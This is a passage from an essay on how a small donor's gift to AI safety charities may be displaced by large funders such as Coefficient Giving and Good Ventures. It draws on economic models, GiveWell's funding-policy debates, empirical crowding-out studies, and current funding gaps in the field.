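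A donor can also announce first to leave more of the giving to others. In the example with wealth of 12 each, suppose Alice can publicly commit to an amount before Bob decides. Her best move is to commit to giving nothing. Bob then gives 6, and the cause gets 6 instead of 8. Good Ventures' early announcement was meant to keep small donors' choices meaningful, but a less generous foundation could use the same tactic to leave more of the funding to others.

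If a donor's aims differ from the funder's, that changes f in the value formula. It doesn't in itself lower r, because Warr's result allows for different tastes.

In the model, a dollar from one source is also a perfect replacement for a dollar from another. A laboratory that depends on one funder, however, might prefer $10,000 from an independent donor, because the money would leave it a little less vulnerable if the funder changed its mind. If Coefficient agrees, it has a reason not to cut its own grant in response.

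### The pleasure of giving

The best-known objection to the model is that it gets donors' motives wrong. It assumes they care only about the total their cause receives, no matter who gives it. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that if this were true, the share of people who give would fall towards zero as the population grew. Since many people in large countries do give to charity, Andreoni concluded that the model has little predictive power. Bernheim (1986) had already found that the assumption about motives has untenable implications.

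Andreoni instead added a "warm glow" to the model, meaning the satisfaction people get from giving itself. A donor who enjoys giving does not regard someone else's gift as a full substitute, and so reduces their own gift less when others give. With this term added, the rich donor with 21 maximises ln(x) + ln(G) + ln(g), where g is the donor's own gift. Alone, this donor gives 14. When the small donor gives 1, the rich donor's gift falls only to about 13.84, so r drops from 0.5 to roughly 0.16.

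In its extreme form, warm glow would make people happy to give money that did no good. Reinstein objects in *Are charities in competition?* that donors do care where their money goes, since they respond to charity ratings and to how deserving the recipients seem. Reinstein regards both extremes as useful mathematical exercises, not descriptions of real people.

Some laboratory evidence supports each side. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment in which income was unexpectedly moved between members of a group who were paying for a shared good. The group's total did not change, as Warr's theorem predicts, but individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory says they should. Both findings can hold because people who lost income cut their contributions too little and people who gained income raised theirs too little, so the errors can cancel.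 A gift from outside the group has no matching loss to cancel the error, so people who adjust too little in this way would displace a smaller share of it than 1 − a.

This should probably give the donor with $10,000 little comfort. Andreoni's argument is about the general public, while Coefficient tries to choose its grants by value per dollar, which makes it about as close to the donor in the original model as anyone is likely to be. Its staff may well enjoy supporting an organisation they helped to build, but it would be odd for Coefficient to keep a grant above its useful size for that reason. Limited attention, separate budgets and the value of independent money are better reasons to expect an r well below 0.98.

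### Choosing a policy for many donors

All the calculations so far hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, apart from their reactions to one gift. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had served three rounds as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, advises donors against this in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). He suggests that they use decision theory as well as thinking about what one more dollar can do.

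Suppose two laboratories each have an essential research project and an optional conference. One pays for the research first and asks donors to fund the conference. The other pays for the conference first and tells donors that the research will stop without them. A donor who considers only what the next dollar would fund will support the second laboratory, although the first has managed its money better. If most donors behave this way, laboratories learn to put their most important work at risk. Mowshowitz says that donors who always insist on being the "funder of last resort" are defecting, a game theory term for profiting at the expense of people who cooperate.

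The decision-theory argument is about donors who reason alike. Perhaps a thousand other people with about $10,000 each are worried about AI, have read the same essays on displacement and are about to reach the same conclusion for the same reasons. If so, the donor can treat the decision as setting a policy for all of them, with $10 million at stake. In the group of 99, a donor who takes the others' gifts as given will contribute 0.12, while one who asks what everyone should give will contribute 6. If all 99 ask what everyone should give, the cause gets 594 instead of 11.88.

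One objection is that other donors will do whatever they were going to do. If one member of the group gives 6 and the other 98 keep reacting as the model predicts, the total rises only from 11.88 to about 11.94, because the others cut their giving by nearly as much as that member adds. Decision theorists disagree about whether people who reason alike should treat their choices as linked even when neither can influence the other. Those who say yes still require the reasoning to be very similar, and few donors go through anything like the same steps. Coefficient certainly doesn't. It has different information and a budget about 200,000 times as large, so the donor can't assume that Coefficient will also decide to be generous.

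A weaker version of the argument avoids the dispute by making cooperation conditional. Faias and colleagues describe a rule of reciprocity, proposed by the economist Robert Sugden, under which people must contribute their share if others are contributing theirs. If everyone agrees on the shares, the outcome is efficient. A donor who follows this rule needs evidence of what others are giving, but doesn't need a theory about linked choices. The incentive argument doesn't depend on linked choices either, because charities respond to the habits of donors as a group, though one person's $10,000 has only a small effect on those habits.

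Policy reasoning can also count against giving to a charity that the major funder supports. Coefficient may overlook a single gift of $10,000, but it is much more likely to notice $10 million a year from like-minded donors and allow for it in its budgets. The displacement rate could then be higher for the policy than for a single gift. A donor who counts the thousand other donors as a reason to give should also include them when estimating r.

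### Dividing the credit

Nuño Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals* that measuring contributions by their counterfactual effect leads to paradoxes when several people contribute.

Suppose a project would do 100 units of good and costs $10,000, and the donor and Coefficient are each willing to pay for it alone. If either didn't pay, the other would, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, and their effects add up to zero even though the project does 100 units of good. Now suppose the project costs $20,000 and each will pay only half. The project can't happen without both of them, so each has a counterfactual effect of 100, and their effects add up to 200 units, twice the good the project does.

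Shapley values avoid both results. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. In the first case, whoever joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing. In the second, whoever joins first adds nothing and the other adds 100. Each contributor therefore averages 50 in both cases. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Shapley values* lists as advantages that the values always add up to the total and that contributors who add the same amount get the same credit. The method gives Alice and Bob each half the credit for filling the gap, which matches GiveWell's proposal that each should pay half.

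However, a donor who tries to maximise credit can do less good. In the earlier example, Coefficient would fund the project anyway, and we now assume that Coefficient would leave any freed money unspent. The donor could instead fund something worth 40 that nobody else will support. If the donor chooses the shared project because it earns 50 units of credit rather than 40, the total value is 100 instead of 140.

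Defenders of Shapley values can answer that the method is meant for people who cooperate, and *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* also recommends it for them. If the donor and Coefficient planned together, they would agree that Coefficient should pay for the shared project and the donor for the other one. The total would be 140, and each would get a Shapley value of 70. That is a good answer, but they would find this plan by looking for the highest total and use Shapley values only to divide the credit afterwards. Someone deciding where to send $10,000 still has to work out what Coefficient will do in each case.

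Shapley values are also very hard to estimate for existential risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* calls them "even more impossible" than randomised trials, because one would need to know how the world would have gone with every combination of contributors. As a crude substitute, it suggests scaling down a project's estimated impact according to the number of people whose help it needs. This can stop five funders from each claiming full credit for one success, but it can't show whether the laboratory will have an extra $10,000 next year.

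## How large funders and other donors respond in practice

The displacement rate of 0.98 comes from a model in which the funder adjusts to every outside dollar. A real funder can instead choose and announce a rule. In the case of SCI's private donor in 2014, GiveWell set a target of $6.8 million, midway between $6.3 million and $7.3 million.

GiveWell used $7.3 million, the most the donor could achieve with $1 million, rather than the $8.3 million the donor wanted. This gave the donor no reason to exaggerate how much they wanted SCI to have. One commenter calculated that if the target were an average of what each side wanted, weighted by the money each controlled, a donor could have raised it by $4.35 million by asking for $25 million and giving $1 million.

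The commenter preferred an average of $6.3 million and $7.3 million weighted by each side's money, about $3.3 million for GiveWell and $1 million for the donor. That gives a target of about $6.5 million and a displacement rate of nearly 0.8. For a gift of $10,000, the same formula gives a rate above 0.99, so a donor with little money would have almost no influence on the target. GiveWell's midpoint gives small gifts the same displacement rate as large ones, but it depends on a private conversation about each gift, which GiveWell could not have with thousands of people.

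### Funging, matching and splitting

A year later, GiveWell's top charities could use over $100 million, and Good Ventures asked how much of that to provide. In GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), co-founder Holden Karnofsky compared three policies a large funder could follow without negotiating with anyone.

Under funging, Good Ventures waits until individuals have done most of their giving in December and then fills whatever funding gaps remain. Under matching, it gives a dollar for every dollar that individuals give. Under splitting, it decides on its fair share of a gap and commits to that amount whatever anyone else does. The table shows the effect of each policy on a charity with a $10 million gap, assuming Good Ventures' fair share is half.

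| Policy | Good Ventures gives if individuals give $2 million | Good Ventures gives if individuals give $3 million | Charity's total in each case | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $8 million | $7 million | $10 million, $10 million | 1 |
| Matching | $2 million | $3 million | $4 million, $6 million | −1 |
| Splitting | $5 million | $5 million | $7 million, $8 million | 0 |

Under funging, Good Ventures always fills the gap that other donors leave, and never pays more than it has to. But this gives individuals a reason to stop donating, because their money only reduces the foundation's grant. Karnofsky expected that most of them would not notice this unless someone pointed it out. He still rejected the policy, because GiveWell did not want to make an offer that appealed only to people who misunderstood it.

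Matching gives individuals an extra reason to donate, but it also lets them decide how much the foundation spends and where. If they neglect the best charity, Good Ventures has to neglect it too. Splitting avoids this but sometimes leaves a charity short, as in the table, where the shortfall is $2 million or $3 million.

Splitting keeps the displacement rate at zero only if the funder sets its share without predicting what others will give. If a foundation commits to 70 per cent of a gap because it expects individuals to cover the other 30 per cent, their expected gifts have already displaced some of its own money. GiveWell did something like this in 2014, when its recommendations to Good Ventures allowed for expected gifts from individuals. Karnofsky settled on 50 per cent partly because nobody could mistake it for a forecast of what others would give.

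He made an exception for the most valuable $24.9 million of needs, which he wanted Good Ventures to cover in full. Its total grant would be the larger of that sum and half of all the needs that suited individual donors. Half came to about $44.4 million, so those needs must have totalled roughly $89 million.

Good Ventures then funded the highest-priority needs first until the money ran out. Individuals could be confident that their gifts would raise a charity's income by the full amount, but those gifts funded the lower-priority half of GiveWell's list. Splitting therefore prevents a donor's gift from displacing the large funder's money, but the gift is still subject to diminishing returns.

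If Good Ventures had fully funded the charities that GiveWell recommended, GiveWell would have stopped recommending them to the public, and it expected individuals to give tens of millions of dollars that year. Karnofsky later explained that with full funding, the foundation's own dollars would have done slightly more good, but the individuals' dollars would have gone to worse charities. He guessed that the loss was bigger than the gain. He also feared that other donors would make a habit of leaving any cause that the foundation entered.

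### Whether splitting really prevents displacement

Karnofsky discussed the three policies with S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, in May 2016. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali had not come across splitting but thought it defensible. The large funder acts first and everyone else responds, which is easier than having many people guess each other's plans at the same time. Splitting also gives individuals a concrete sum to aim for. Ali said economists had given splitting little attention partly because they study what fundraisers do, and fundraisers mostly use matching.

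Ali expected the harm from funging to appear slowly. In laboratory games, players take time to react when their incentives change, but they move towards the behaviour that theory predicts. Donors might likewise need a couple of years to realise that their gifts made no difference. This counts against a commenter's suggestion on the 2015 post that GiveWell try a different policy each year and compare the results, because one good year under funging would prove very little.

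The conversation also produced a compromise in which Good Ventures could pay half of each gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then fill part of what was left. Suppose the gap is $10 million, Good Ventures pays $5 million and individuals give $2 million. If Good Ventures then covers half of the remaining $3 million, every extra dollar from an individual lowers its second grant by 50 cents, a displacement rate of 0.5.

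GiveWell also considered a version in which Good Ventures would ensure that the charity got at least 80 per cent of what it needed. In the example, Good Ventures would add $1 million to bring the total to $8 million. An individual's extra dollar would be fully displaced if individuals together gave less than $3 million, and not displaced at all once they gave more. Nobody could know in advance which case applied to their own gift.

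Carl Shulman, who did consulting work for GiveWell, found a more serious problem. Splitting removes displacement within a year, but a charity's unmet needs often carry over into the next. Suppose a donor gives $10,000 this December to a charity whose needs all carry over. Next year's gap is $10,000 smaller, so Good Ventures, which pays half of it, gives $5,000 less. The remaining $5,000 lowers its grant by $2,500 the year after, and by $1,250 the year after that. After three years, these reductions have offset 87.5 per cent of the gift.

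When unmet needs carry over from year to year, a funder that pays half of a charity's gap can end up paying for nearly everything. If a charity has $100 million of new needs each year and no other donors, Good Ventures pays $50 million in the first year. In the second year the gap is $150 million, so it pays $75 million. The yearly grant keeps rising towards $100 million, the full amount of each year's new needs, but the charity gets the money later than it could have.

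Displacement is lower when some needs lapse before anyone can meet them. If a share x of unmet needs lapses each year, then a share x of each dollar given goes to needs that would otherwise have lapsed that year. Good Ventures would have funded half of the remaining 1 − x the following year, and the other half would again have been at risk of lapsing. Summed over all years, the lasting gain is 2x/(1 + x) per dollar, so the long-run displacement rate is (1 − x)/(1 + x).

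| Unmet needs that lapse each year | Lasting gain from a $100 gift | Long-run displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18 | 0.82 |
| 25% | $40 | 0.60 |
| 50% | $67 | 0.33 |

When p is 0.65, the donor with $10,000 breaks even at a rate of about 0.82. So if only a tenth of the laboratory's unmet needs lapsed each year, the donor would do equally well by supporting the alternative cause. Needs in AI safety probably lapse faster than that. A researcher who gets no offer this winter takes another job, and the chance to test a model before release ends when the company releases it.

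A commenter pointed out another effect that favours early donors, and Shulman agreed. A young organisation that gets more money this year may grow and be able to use more next year, so the gift may enlarge its next funding gap instead of shrinking it.

A funder could avoid most of this delayed displacement by paying for half of each year's new needs and ignoring whatever was left over from earlier years. It would then have less control over the charity's total income, as funders usually do when they leave room for other donors.

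### Why GiveWell dropped the policy

None of these criticisms ended the arrangement. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) raised his estimate of how much good the foundation could do with money it saved. In 2015 he had assumed that the last dollar Good Ventures ever gave would do about as much good as giving cash to very poor people. A year later he tentatively guessed that it would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities.

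In a rough calculation, he imagined four developments that might reveal a much better use for billions of dollars, such as a large and urgent need for work on AI risk. He gave each a 10 per cent chance, independent of the others, so the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. If the better use did five times as much good as the top charities, saved money would be worth about 1.7 times as much as money given to those charities, even if it achieved nothing in the other 66 per cent of cases.

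Following that argument alone would have cut the grants to almost nothing. Karnofsky recommended $50 million anyway, close to the previous year's level, because he didn't trust the estimate and thought sudden changes would make it hard for charities and other donors to plan. From then on, Good Ventures' budget for the top charities did not depend on the size of their funding gaps. Karnofsky still favoured splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems.

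As with a fixed budget for AI safety, this stopped individual gifts from displacing the large funder's money from the group of charities as a whole, but not from any single charity. In *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* (2016), GiveWell dealt with the remaining problem by ranking funding gaps after allowing for the $50 million it expected from Good Ventures, so that individuals could see what still needed money.

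### How much a large funder ought to pay

Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected that half was far too low a share for Good Ventures. The foundation planned to give away around $10 billion, while other GiveWell donors were giving tens of millions a year, so Hoffman thought its fair share was probably more than 80 per cent. He also saw no reason to guard against other donors withdrawing when they had not yet done so.

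Karnofsky replied that the share should reflect what individuals might give in the long run. He expected their giving to grow, but more slowly if the foundation paid for everything. Basing the share on their current gifts would also have brought back the problem that splitting was supposed to solve, because individuals who gave less would have been assigned a smaller share. He claimed only that 50 per cent was within the range of reasonable long-run answers.

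Hoffman also questioned whether partial funding was honest. He said it told the public that Good Ventures considered these charities among the best uses of its money and that there was not enough money to support them fully, and he doubted that both could be true. He called the episode "funding gap theater" and suggested offering refunds to donors who felt misled, though he accepted that nobody meant to deceive them. Karnofsky replied that ordinary donors would correctly assume that a charity would deliver more bed nets if they gave than if they didn't.

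That defence holds for a single year. It is weaker if the foundation would have paid for the same nets a year or two later, and in that case Shulman's point about carryover is a stronger objection than Hoffman's point about fairness. For someone with $10,000 to give, whether the funder's share is fixed matters more than whether it is 50 or 80 per cent. If the share is fixed at 80 per cent, a charity with a $10 million gap still needs $2 million from others, and a gift towards that sum raises the charity's income by the full amount of the gift. The higher share only means that it takes less money from other donors to fill the gap.

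A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed that the major funder provide at least 80 per cent of top charities' funding, leaving individual donors 20 per cent or less. It argued that partly funded top charities were absorbing money that could have started new ones. Under the proposal, small donors would have more reason to look for projects the funder had missed, and those who preferred to follow the funder's lead could give to a fund run by its staff. The charities would depend more on one source, but the funder could promise early warning and gradual reductions if it ever withdrew.

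Whether that would work depends on where the displaced small donors would give instead. If they turned to promising new projects, full funding would make better use of everyone's money. Karnofsky thought that GiveWell's donors would mostly turn to less effective charities. A commenter on the post questioned this, because GiveWell could recommend the next-best programmes, such as cash transfers, which can probably absorb a lot of money. Someone else doubted that new charities were short of funding. Nobody in the exchange had data on what donors would do. The answer may differ between causes, because someone who gives to AI safety after reading about displacement is more likely to look for neglected projects than someone who found a bed-net charity through a newspaper.

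In another post, Hoffman argued that a big funder drives away attention more than money. He had heard people talk as if a question was being handled because it was on Open Philanthropy's to-do list, when in fact this meant that nobody had found time for it. He thought early donors could do a lot of good in such cases by keeping a project going until the foundation had time to evaluate it.

### Implicit matches in AI safety

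In AI safety, donations from others can increase what a large funder gives instead of displacing it. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. This is most common in policy work, where legislators and officials care who pays for advice. Once a group has reached its limit, a dollar from another donor allows it to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

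Suppose a policy group needs $4 million, accepts at most half of its income from Good Ventures and has raised $1.5 million elsewhere. Good Ventures can give another $1.5 million, which leaves the group $1 million short. If the donor gives $10,000, Good Ventures can add another $10,000, so the displacement rate is −1. In the running example, where p = 1, such a gift is worth 1.4 times as much as one that doesn't change how much Good Ventures gives.

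A group that accepts at most a share k of its income from one funder can take k/(1 − k) dollars from that funder for each dollar from others. Lowering the limit from 50 to 40 per cent reduces this amount from $1 to about 67 cents, and the value of the gift from 1.4 to about 1.27.

Outside donations lead Good Ventures to give more only under two conditions. Good Ventures must want to give more than the group will accept, because otherwise the group's limit makes no difference. The group must also still be short of money. Once outsiders have given $2 million and Good Ventures has matched them, the group has the $4 million it needs, and the next outside dollar may replace one of the foundation's.

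Basnak, a grantmaker who supports organisations that raise money for effective charities, writes that funders of such organisations often cap their own support at a share of a grantee's budget to encourage it to find other donors. These funders assess the charity on its full projected budget and judge all of it worth funding, so a partial grant doesn't mean that they see little value in the remaining work.

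If a funder pays 40 per cent of a planned budget of $2 million, it gives $800,000 whatever others do, which is splitting, and the displacement rate is zero. If its limit is instead 40 per cent of the money that actually comes in, each outside dollar brings in another 67 cents. A donor who hears only that "our main funder covers 40 per cent" cannot tell which limit applies.

Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find more donors. It invites people who give at least $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about matching opportunities. A donor with $10,000 is more likely to hear about a match from the charity.

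### What to ask the charity

Donors can estimate the displacement rate, r, most directly by asking the charity what its main funder would do without the gift. If the funder has promised to cover any shortfall, r is close to 1. If the funder has committed a fixed sum, r is close to zero until the grant comes up for renewal. If the charity is turning away the funder's money to stay under a limit, r is negative.

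Charities want donations, so they have an incentive to give an encouraging answer. Questions about the past are harder to get wrong, such as whether the main funder changed its grant the last time fundraising came in well above or below plan. A donor can also ask whether the funder's application form covers other income and reserves, and when the current grant ends. A charity that has never thought about these questions will probably give a vague answer, in which case trying a range of values for r is better than trusting one.

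Renewal dates matter especially in AI safety because the big grants now run for several years. A $10,000 gift to Redwood in December 2026 is unlikely to change the two-year grant that Coefficient has already promised, but it might leave Redwood with slightly larger reserves when it next applies, and Coefficient might then give less. This is what Shulman calls delayed displacement. Less of the gift is displaced if Redwood spends it on something that could not have waited.

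Donors can sometimes ask the funder what it thinks of a charity. Basnak's organisation does not publish its assessments of individual grantees, but it has discussed them with interested donors many times. A large funder may be less willing to spend time on a $10,000 gift, though several donors considering the same charity could ask together.

### What researchers have measured

Economists have measured crowding out many times, but mostly by studying how small donors react to a government or a big foundation. The donor with $10,000 needs to know instead how much a big foundation cuts its grant when small donors give. The evidence also comes from other causes, such as education and poverty relief, so none of the percentages can be used as estimates of r. But the evidence can be used to test GiveWell's fear that a big funder drives other donors away.

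The broadest review is de Wit and Bekkers's *Government support and charitable donations* (2016), a meta-analysis of earlier studies. About two-thirds of the estimates showed donations falling as government support rose, and one-third showed them rising. The average effect varied greatly with the research method. In experiments, people gave 64 cents less on average for each extra dollar of government support, but in studies of real-world data they gave 6 cents more.

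The experiments are often versions of a simple game. *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes one in which researchers gave some students $18 each and their anonymous partners $2 each, and let the students pass on as much as they liked. Other students started with $15 and their partners with $5, as if a tax had already moved $3. A student who cares only about how much each person ends up with, and who would give at least $3 in the $18 version, should give exactly $3 less in the $15 version.

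Players in such a game can see exactly what the other person already has, but most real donors do not know how much a charity gets from the government, so they cannot adjust their giving in response. That probably explains part of the gap between the two kinds of study's results. It also suggests that donors who follow Coefficient's budget closely may behave more like the players than like the general public.

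Real-world studies have a different weakness, which is that a charity with a good reputation may attract both government grants and private gifts, and this can hide any crowding out. Researchers in the UK avoided much of this problem by following 5,000 charities that applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005 and comparing changes in income at those that won grants and those that didn't. Winning a grant did not reduce income from other sources, and even raised it slightly for medium-sized charities.

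In the United States, by contrast, people gave 8 per cent less to education where states spent lottery revenue on it. Some states advertised what the lottery was paying for, which explained part of the drop. People apparently cut their donations more when told that the cause already had money.

Charities can cause crowding out themselves. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied a panel of more than 8,000 charities and estimated that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75 per cent of its value. They then separated donors who chose to give less from charities that had stopped asking. Reduced fundraising accounted for between 70 per cent and more than all of the drop, depending on which charities Andreoni and Payne included. (It can exceed 100 per cent because some donors responded to the grant by giving slightly more.)

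*Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that after a charity receives a $1,000 government grant, donors would give $41 more if its fundraising stayed the same. But the charity spends $141 less on fundraising, which reduces donations by $757. Private giving therefore falls by $716. Including the $141 it saves, the charity has about $425 more to spend on its work.

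If AI safety charities behave the same way, a charity that isn't asking for money after a big grant may still have good uses for more. Its staff may have decided that writing to small donors is no longer worth their time. Donors therefore have a reason to contact a charity directly instead of waiting for an appeal. However, Andreoni and Payne's estimates may not apply well to a specialised research laboratory, which has little mass fundraising to cut.

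Support from a respected foundation can also attract donors. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?* (Karlan and List, 2020) describes an experiment with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses and farms. TechnoServe wrote to 61,466 people who had never given to it and offered to match their gifts two to one. Half the letters named the Gates Foundation as the source of the matching money, and the other half said the source was anonymous.

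Naming the foundation raised the share of people who gave within three months from 0.84 to 1.06 per cent, and the average amount per letter from 31 to 44 cents. These are increases of 26 and 42 per cent, but from a very low base. Across roughly 30,000 letters, the extra giving came to about $4,000.

TechnoServe ran a separate test to check whether the Gates name might only have undone the harm of an anonymous match that put people off. It offered some of 52,988 previous donors a Gates match and others no match. The match raised the share who gave from 0.47 to 0.86 per cent and the amount given per letter from 16 to 28 cents. This rules out that explanation, but it can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the match.

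Karlan and List think the Gates Foundation's name worked mainly as a sign of quality, with people assuming the foundation had checked the charity carefully. The effect was about five times as large among people who had already given to poverty charities that the foundation supported. In a separate survey, telling people about the foundation's support raised the share who rated TechnoServe high quality from 27 to 35 per cent. The researchers do not rule out simpler explanations, such as the appeal of a famous name.

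Coefficient's support could send a similar signal to people who know little about AI safety. Coefficient's staff would probably learn little from a small donor's $10,000 gift, because they have usually studied the grantee in much more depth than the donor has.

More recent evidence comes from MacKenzie Scott, who has given charities more than $14 billion with no restrictions on how they use it. The Center for Effective Philanthropy studied the gifts for three years, and Fortune (2025) reported no sign so far of the loss of interest from other donors that some observers had expected. Fundraisers quoted in The NonProfit Times' *Study: Scott's Gifts Provide Both Cash & Credibility* believed the money had made them more credible to their usual donors. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Breaking the Mold* (2025) also cites a five-year analysis of large, unrestricted grants from the Ballmer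 Group, another major funder, which likewise found no harm to fundraising.

These gifts resemble Coefficient's grants more closely than government subsidies do, because a single donor suddenly supplies a large part of a charity's income. But the findings rely heavily on recipients' own reports. *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that 632 of 1,545 charities answered the survey in the study's second year. Charities that had struggled may have been less likely to reply. The center had itself received $10 million from Scott. Recipients also can't know who would have given to them if Scott had not.

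Economists have also not settled whether grants drive away other donors or attract them. Gayle (2024), in *The extent to which government grants to nonprofit organizations crowd-out or crowd-in*, calls this an "unresolved debate". Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that a large funder's arrival usually drives away most other donors, at least when those donors pay little attention to the funder.

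AI safety may be an exception, because so many of its donors do follow what other funders give. If they react like the players in the experiments, Coefficient's growth will lead some of them to leave the field. The loss would be greatest at policy groups that limit how much they take from one source, because a group that loses an outside donor may also have to refuse an equal amount from Good Ventures.

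## Finding what the major funder leaves unfunded

A gift can't displace Coefficient's money if Coefficient was never going to fund the work. In 2024, Levin listed several kinds of work that Coefficient is unlikely to fund: areas that the large funders have decided against, groups that do better with a wider mix of donors, projects too small or urgent for a big funder to assess in time, and political campaigns, where the law limits each gift. Coefficient also has too few staff to look at some projects that it would probably support.

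These funding gaps can close within months, and donors still mention some that have already closed. Before relying on a gap, a donor needs to know why it exists and what would show that it has closed.

### A field with one main funder

Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, estimated that Good Ventures often supplied 80 per cent of a group's budget. Such a group would lose most of its income if the couple behind Good Ventures decided to stop funding it.

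In 2024, Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes and, by default, take up no new causes in the near term. The work it dropped made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees and said that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

The field has become less dependent on Coefficient since then. Summing the rows of the *AI safety funder bulletin* gives Coefficient 72 per cent of the funding in 2025 and 56 per cent in 2026. Its own giving more than doubled, but the other funders' total rose about fivefold, from $154 million to $780 million. However, $250 million of that $780 million is from the OpenAI Foundation, and an organisation that evaluates OpenAI's models can hardly accept it. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share in 2026 is 65 per cent.

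### Work that Good Ventures has ruled out

If Good Ventures rules out an area, a project there can meet Coefficient's funding bar and still get nothing from the foundation. Moskovitz said in 2024 that energy, attention, stress and political influence were tighter constraints than money, since he and Cari Tuna may have to defend any unusual grant in public. Giving Good Ventures more money therefore doesn't get these projects funded.

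Todd listed areas that Good Ventures had stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and outreach to high-school students. The list also included the rationality community, a network of people interested in better reasoning whose main website is LessWrong. Todd guessed that groups in the neglected areas could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in AI safety.

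Todd had just been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Todd estimated that in that round, groups in these areas faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as elsewhere. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million. It gave over $19 million and still could not fill all the funding gaps.

In the running example, Coefficient's marginal grant is worth 0.6 per dollar. A group just short of the higher bar would therefore be worth between 0.9 and 1.8 per dollar. A gift to that group could still displace some of Tallinn's money, but this would do little harm because the money would probably go to another group held to the same bar.

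However, other donors may already cover what Good Ventures won't. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, wrote in late 2024 that the team had spent years looking for right-of-centre policy projects. He said its other donors had millions of dollars ready, perhaps tens of millions, but there were too few good projects to fund. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the team didn't know most of the people who could do such work. Both could be right, since people are less likely to start a conservative AI policy group if they think the main funder won't support it.

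Good Ventures has also reversed some of its decisions. In October 2025 it became open to work on AI sentience again, and agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects case by case. The following July, Habryka announced a platform in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) where several funders share applications and split the cost of grants they all want to make. Moskovitz was one of the biggest funders in its first round. Groups in the rationality community can now apply to him for funding through a process that one of their own members runs. Each funder still chooses what to support, so his participation doesn't necessarily mean he is funding LessWrong again.

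A recent grant from Coefficient to a similar group is the clearest sign that an area has reopened. Donors can look for one in the list of grants on Coefficient's website, though the list is incomplete.

### Groups that need a different donor

Coefficient Giving argues that officials care who pays for policy advice, so a conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European donors. Todd thought that more than 20 think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American funder.

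Evaluators need to be independent of the companies whose models they test. METR, which measures what advanced AI systems can do, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation. An evaluator might also hesitate to rely on gifts from Anthropic's staff, so the wealth now entering the field may make donors with no connection to an AI company more valuable.

The donor's identity matters here, as well as the money. An American who sends $10,000 to a Brussels think tank makes it less dependent on Good Ventures but doesn't add to its European funding. Todd mentions opportunities in China that only Chinese citizens can fund.

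In other cases, the group needs more donors. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025) lists the funding status of several advocacy groups, including the Secure AI Project, which it says wanted more individual donors "at any amount" to show a broader base of support. If the number of supporters is what matters, the first $100 achieves nearly as much as $10,000, and the donor can give the rest elsewhere. A larger gift makes more sense if the group limits Good Ventures' share of its income, because the gift then allows it to accept more from the foundation too.

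This gap closes once the group has enough outside money to accept everything Good Ventures is offering. After that, the group may still want the donor's $10,000, but only for what the money will buy.

### Small and urgent projects

Assessing a $20,000 grant can take nearly as long as assessing a much larger one. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Over 2,000 working hours, $30 million is $15,000 an hour, so a $10,000 grant justifies about 40 minutes of a grantmaker's time, including paperwork.

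Todd thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss grants to individuals, grants that had to be paid quickly, and new organisations that needed less than $250,000. He suggested that small donors act as "angel donors", who find promising projects early and pass them on to Open Philanthropy once the projects are ready to grow.

A few funders specialise in this work. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, began making fast grants in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, but it is in a transitional period and may pay late. According to the bulletin's latest figures, the three together give about $13 million a year, under 1 per cent of the field's total.

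Early money can be valuable even if a larger funder would have paid eventually. On Lightcone Commons, selected grantors can give a project $10,000 immediately. If the next funding round funds the project, the $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. The displacement rate is then 1 by design, but the project has started up to three months sooner. A project that the round rejects keeps the $10,000.

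Coefficient has made this gap much smaller for new organisations. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of AI safety groups. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Testing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launching and expanding an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
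| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Founding large organisations or expanding proven ones |

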